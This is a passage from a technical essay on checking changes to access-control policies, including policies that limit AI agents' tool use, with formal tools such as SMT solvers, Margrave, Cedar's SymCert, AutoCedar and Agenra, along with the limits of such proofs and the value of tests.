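
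The gained access is new ∧ ¬old. Its second part excludes everything in the first half of the new formula, which leaves

m ∧ (a ≤ 2000) ∧ ¬(s ∧ (a ≤ 500) ∧ ¬g).

A solver might return a manager's $2,000 refund in production, which the company wanted to allow. To look for other gains, a reviewer can add a condition such as g to the query. The formula then simplifies to m ∧ (a ≤ 2000) ∧ g, and a manager's $20 refund in staging satisfies it. The old second rule denied that refund, but the colleague's version allows it because its staging condition applies only to the support role.

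| Request | Old policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| support, $500, production | allow | allow |
| support, $20, staging | deny | deny |
| manager, $2,000, production | deny | allow |
| manager, $2,000.01, production | deny | deny |
| manager, $20, staging | deny | **allow** |

A sensible scenario file for the new policy might well contain the first four rows, and the policy would pass. If the colleague restores the rule that denies every refund in staging, the new formula gains the condition ¬g. The query then requires both g and ¬g, so no request can satisfy it, whatever the amount or combination of roles.

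The query for gained access also matches a manager's refund of −$20, so a solver could return that request and expose the new rule's missing lower limit. The support rule has no lower limit either, but the comparison doesn't detect this because, like a replay, it misses errors that both versions share.

If a policy can ask for approval as well as allow or deny, a team needs to compare the versions twice, once on the requests that each allows outright and once on those that each does not deny. In Microsoft's tutorial, rewording a message changed the decision on `transfer_funds` from "ask for approval" to "deny". The first comparison would show no difference, and the second would show lost access.

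### Margrave's decision diagrams

An administrator discovers that a company's website is exposing confidential data, quickly edits the policy and reloads the page. The data is gone, but reloading the page doesn't show what else the edit changed. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) opens with a similar case and presents Margrave, a tool that finds such changes in XACML policies.

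Margrave uses decision diagrams instead of an SMT solver. It turns each attribute value, such as "the role is faculty", into a yes-or-no variable, and each policy into a kind of flow chart that checks these variables in a fixed order and ends in "permit", "deny" or "not applicable". Identical branches share one copy, which usually keeps the diagram small. To compare two policies, Margrave goes through both diagrams together and labels each end point with the pair of decisions, such as "deny, then permit". The result describes the whole change impact, and users can query it.

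The main example is a university's policy on grades. Someone adds teaching assistants to the policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight newly permitted kinds of request, four of which involve external grades, which only faculty should assign. Someone can find this error without writing down a requirement beforehand, but they have to read the list and notice that external grades should not be on it. After the correction, the list contains only requests involving teaching assistants and internal grades.

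Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the policy of a working academic conference management system. The policy had 50 yes-or-no variables, which give about 10^15 combinations of values. Margrave built the diagram in about two seconds and compared two versions of the policy in two milliseconds.

Margrave handled only part of XACML. It left out different data types and complex conditions, and Fisler and colleagues thought simulation and testing would suit some of these features better. Margrave could not directly analyze a $500 limit as a number.

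### A translation with a proof

SMT solvers can reason about numbers and text, but a mistake in translating a policy for the solver would make its proof apply to a different policy. According to *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), a good analysis needs to be sound, meaning it never misses a real violation, and complete, meaning every violation it reports can really happen. AWS uses a tool called Zelkova a billion times a day to analyze policies for its cloud services. Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms.

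Cedar's designers restricted the language so that an analysis could have both properties. Group membership was one difficulty. Suppose a rule applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Real groups never form such a loop, but a solver without this constraint will report that the rule could apply. Cutler and colleagues explain that a general statement that no group may contain itself makes the formulas undecidable, so no method can settle all of them. In practice, the solver runs out of time or returns "unknown". Cedar's translation therefore states the condition only for the finite number of users, groups and resources that a given policy can refer to.

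AWS released the translation and an example tool as open source in June 2025. Its *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how a harmless-looking rewrite can remove permissions. A photo application has one rule that lets people view and comment on their own photos and on any public PNG or JPEG. A developer splits it into three shorter rules: owners may view and comment on their photos, anyone may view and comment on image files, and nobody may view or comment on private files. The tool reports that the new version is "Less Permissive" for both actions, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. Replacing the general prohibition with an exception to the second rule makes the two versions equivalent.

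The faulty rewrite would pass three obvious scenarios: an owner views a public photo, a stranger views the same photo, and a stranger tries to view a private photo and fails. The problem appears only when an owner tries to view their own private photo.

SymCert is a framework for proving such analyses correct. Torlak wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proofs show that the translated formula always agrees with Cedar's own definition of a decision, and that every counterexample from the solver corresponds to a possible request with possible data. The program is about 2,200 lines long, and its proofs are about 22,000. Torlak reports that during development, the proofs caught subtle bugs in how the translation simplified formulas and handled errors.

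The theorems assume that the solver is correct, and they don't cover the production version, which is a separate Rust program. AWS checks that program every day by running random inputs through both versions and comparing the results.

The solver also searches over possible stored data. An answer from SymCert covers every set of users, groups and attributes that fits the schema, whereas a scenario covers only the data its author wrote down. In the earlier example, "Aaron may not read Andrew's list" kept passing because the interns were never readers of the list in the test data. If a reviewer asks the solver whether Aaron can ever read a list he doesn't own, it will find data in which the interns' team is a reader, and return that data with the request.

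Comparing two versions of a policy would not reveal access gained through sharing a list, because sharing leaves the policy unchanged. To detect access that comes from changes in the data, a reviewer has to check a stated requirement.

### What reviewers can ask

Cedar's command-line tool offers eleven checks of single rules or whole policies. The most useful for a review answer these questions:

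| Question | When a reviewer might ask it |
| --- | --- |
| Do the two versions allow exactly the same requests? | after a rewrite that should change nothing |
| Does the old version allow everything that the new one allows? | to show that a change adds no access |
| Does the new version allow everything that the old one allows? | to show that a change removes no access |
| Is there no request that both policies allow? | when two agents must have separate powers |
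| Does the policy deny every request of this kind? | to rule out an action, or to find one blocked by accident |
| Does the policy allow every request of this kind? | to find conditions that no longer restrict anything |
| Can this rule ever cause an error? | because Cedar skips rules that do |

The tool checks one type of actor, one action and one type of resource at a time, so comparing two complete policies takes one run per combination in the schema. That is quick enough in practice. Torlak's demonstration tool ran all its checks on eight example applications, and the slowest application took 448 queries and seven seconds. In three of the applications, the tool found rules that were redundant or that another rule made pointless.

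### AWS's tools for new access and for agents

Customers who write ordinary AWS policies can check them with a ready-made service, IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes three checks. The first, `check-no-new-access`, tests whether an updated policy allows anything that the existing one doesn't. It returns PASS or FAIL, and AWS's *Checks for validating policies* notes that each run costs money. Customers can also use it to compare their policies with sample reference policies that AWS publishes. The other two checks test whether a policy withholds specified access and whether it could make a resource public.

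This check detects only added permissions, so an edit that removed every permission an agent needs would pass. A team would also want a check like Uber's automatic simulation, which runs only when someone removes access and so misses added permissions.

Huawei Cloud's *Checking New Access Granted by Policies* describes a similar check. The user decides whether any new access it finds was intended. If not, they should edit the policy and check again; otherwise, they should save it.

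AWS also uses Cedar to control what agents may do. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), teams can describe a rule in ordinary language, which the service converts into Cedar. A gateway then checks each tool request against the resulting policy. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that an agent's language model is unpredictable and open to prompt injection, so security designers must treat it as an untrusted actor. By the same reasoning, a policy written by a language model needs an independent check.

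### Policies written by language models

A solver can perform that check if someone states what the policy should do. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) note in *AUTOCEDAR* that AgentCore's policy service analyzes generated policies for general faults but does not compare them with a reviewed statement of each requirement. Their system, AutoCedar, builds such a statement before a language model writes the policy.

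The statement has two parts for each kind of request. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set that it must not exceed. If P is the set of requests that the finished policy allows, the solver has to prove

floor ⊆ P ⊆ ceiling

where ⊆ means "is contained in". In the running example, a musician shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The floor contains downloads by band members and by the producer of tracks that are not under embargo. The list is complete, so the ceiling is the same set. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy, the solver returned a request in which the producer downloads a track under embargo.

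In AutoCedar, a language model translates each sentence of the requirements into a small condition, a reviewer (a person or another model) approves or rejects it, and a program combines the approved conditions into the floor and ceiling. The model then writes a policy. After each failed check, it gets the counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, but it can't change the floor or ceiling.

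The main experiment tested two systems on 200 written requirements, each with a correct policy that neither system saw. When a language model wrote the policy directly, the result matched the correct policy on every request in 132 cases (66%). The same model within AutoCedar produced a match in 178 cases (89%). Three of AutoCedar's runs produced no policy.

In the other 19 cases, the solver proved that the policy satisfied its floors and ceilings on every request, but the policy was still wrong because the floors or ceilings were wrong. In 17 of the 19, a floor required access that the correct policy denies. A proof over all requests is therefore subject to the oracle problem, just as a scenario test is.

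One such mistake can come from the schema. If it records "band member" as a user's role without saying which band, members of any band may download the album. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that no later check can detect this, so a reviewer has to notice it in the schema.

Another test compared AutoCedar with direct generation on 316 requests from three collections of requirements, for a hospital system, a university's course registration and a conference manager. Here each method had to write its own schema. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation's schemas could express 253, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly. If requests that a schema could not express count as failures, AutoCedar decided 85% of the 316 requests correctly and direct generation decided 34%.

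Real requirements may be harder. A language model wrote the 200 descriptions from exact specifications, so they are more explicit than most company documents. The experiments also did not measure how well people do as reviewers, although the floors and ceilings would depend on human reviewers in an organization that takes the method seriously.

### Certificates for sequences of calls

The comparisons so far treat each request separately. If permissions can run out, a reviewer needs to know which whole sequences still work, as the example with two deletions showed. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues define a revision as preserving if every workflow (a sequence of calls and their results) that the old grants admit is also admissible under the new ones:

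workflows(old) ⊆ workflows(new).

There are usually too many workflows to list, so Agenra looks for a certificate that pairs each possible state of the old grants with a state of the new ones. For each pair, the new grants must cover every call that the old grants cover, and the states after the call must also form a pair. If this holds for every pair, and the starting states are paired, then the new grants cover every workflow that the old ones cover, whatever its length.

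Suppose the old policy allows one deletion of A and the new policy allows two. After one deletion, the old grant has no uses left and the new grant has one. The old policy can't authorize anything further, so the new policy has nothing left to match, and the revision is preserving. In the example with two deletions, the old and new grants can't be paired this way, because only the old grants still allow B to be deleted after A.

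Some kinds of edit always have a certificate. Examples are raising a limit, adding a grant at the end of the list, and swapping two neighboring grants that never cover the same request. For other edits, a program proposes a pairing and Lean checks it, which takes about a tenth of a second.

The researchers tested this on 51 revisions of a small policy, including all 24 orders of four grants. A separate program explored every possible workflow and found that 21 of the revisions were preserving. Agenra certified all 21. Sixteen of them were edits of the standard kinds, and five needed a proposed pairing. Agenra certified none of the remaining 30, and replaying a lost workflow for each confirmed that the workflow had stopped working.

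The researchers wrote the edits themselves, so the perfect score does not predict how often the method would succeed on edits in real companies. Agenra can fail to certify a harmless edit, so a missing certificate does not prove that an edit is harmful. The certificates also cover only one call at a time, not several running at once.

Preserving workflows does not make a revision safe. In the deletion example above, the new policy keeps every old workflow but also lets the agent delete A twice. In a separate set of eight cases, four of the five actual changes that Agenra certified also allowed something forbidden. The researchers found the same problem in an application where an agent sends the public part of a report to Alice once. Agenra certifies raising the limit on address lookups to two, which is harmless because it lets the agent check the address again. It also certifies raising the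 limit on sending to two, which lets the agent send the report a second time if a person approves again.

Agenra can look for forbidden sequences by searching all workflows up to a chosen length. For the report task, a search of up to six events visited 66,575 states and took less than a second. A search of up to eight events visited 12.3 million states and took more than two and a half minutes. The search is exhaustive only up to that length, so any conclusion about longer sequences needs the same kind of assumption as Gaudel's regularity hypothesis.

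### What the proofs leave out

A proof about a policy does not show that the software consults the policy. A solver could have proved the gate's rules correct at the bank whose loan service never called the gate. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states that the service checks all agent traffic that passes through its gateways, so neither the check nor any proof about the policy covers a tool that an agent can reach by another route.

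The proof also depends on the schema. In an example by Cutler and colleagues, a team merges two rules for a code repository, one for writing and one for triaging issues, into a single rule for both actions. Under the current schema, the two versions are equivalent. If someone later adds a new action to the schema as a member of the "write" action, the merged rule allows it, but the original pair does not. The team therefore has to rerun the proof whenever the schema changes, which for an agent could mean every time a server adds a tool.

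Live data may not fit the schema. Torlak's theorems assume that every user and resource mentioned in the policy or request exists in the data. Without this assumption, missing records could violate nearly every interesting property. Fisler and colleagues let users of their tool, Margrave, specify that nobody is both faculty and student, but note that someone then has to make sure the organization keeps the two roles apart. The comparison can also leave out part of the policy. Cedar's command-line tool ignores policy templates, which some applications use to give permissions to individual users, and prints a warning when it does so.

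A comparison shows what changed, and a person has to decide whether the change was wanted. In the refund example, the solver's first answer was a newly allowed request that the company had asked for. A reviewer who stopped there would also have approved the error in staging.

Some policies can't be translated in a useful way. Rego belongs to a family of languages based on Datalog, in which rules can refer to themselves. Cutler and colleagues point out that no program can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, so a complete comparison tool for Rego would be difficult to build. Policies that pass a request to a classifier model are no easier to translate, because nobody has a short formula for when a model will classify an email as coercive.

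### When rights can be passed on

Some actions change permissions. Andrew can share his list, Jane can remove the "Private" tag from a photo, and an agent might create helper agents and give them some of its own permissions. A reviewer might then want to know whether any series of permitted steps could give an agent access to payroll, which is a harder question to answer.

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every system. They described a system as a table with a row for each actor, a column for each actor or resource, and a set of rights in each cell. A command checks that certain rights are in the table and then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes actors and resources. They asked whether some series of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not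 have it.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. Each actor represents one cell of the program's memory, the rights record what the cell contains, and the commands carry out the program's steps, creating a new actor whenever the program needs more memory. The designer arranges for the forbidden right to appear only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether the right appears could therefore predict whether any program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

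This does not contradict the results for Cedar. SymCert's proofs cover single decisions under any stored data, not which data an agent could create through a series of actions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's result concerns systems in general, and many particular systems are easier to analyze. They showed that an algorithm can answer the question if each command makes only one change to the table. An algorithm can also answer it if no command can create actors or resources, because the number of possible tables is then finite. A company that caps the number of helper agents and resources can in principle check every arrangement, though there may be too many to check in practice.

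### The case for tests

Tests run the real system, including the parts that nobody modelled. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues found such parts when they studied a change to Dyad, an open-source tool for building applications with AI. Its developers had raised the free agent's limit from five messages to ten, and Agenra certified the change. The researchers then ran Dyad's own message-counting code. The limits were as expected for successful messages, but Dyad also restores a failed message to the user's allowance and resets the count after a time, and the model left out both behaviours. The certificate therefore applies only to successful messages sent one after another within a single period.

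Cedar's developers have a similar reason to keep testing. They had proved important properties of the language's design, but not of the Rust program that customers run. By 2024, they had found nearly two dozen bugs through tests that gave the program and the Lean model the same random policies, data and requests, and through tests of the program alone.

A solver can also improve the tests by finding specific requests that no one had thought to list, such as the manager's $20 refund in staging. After the colleague restores the missing rule, the team can use a test account to send that request through the live refund service in staging. If the refund goes through, the service is using an old version of the policy, passed the policy the wrong environment, or did not check the policy at all.
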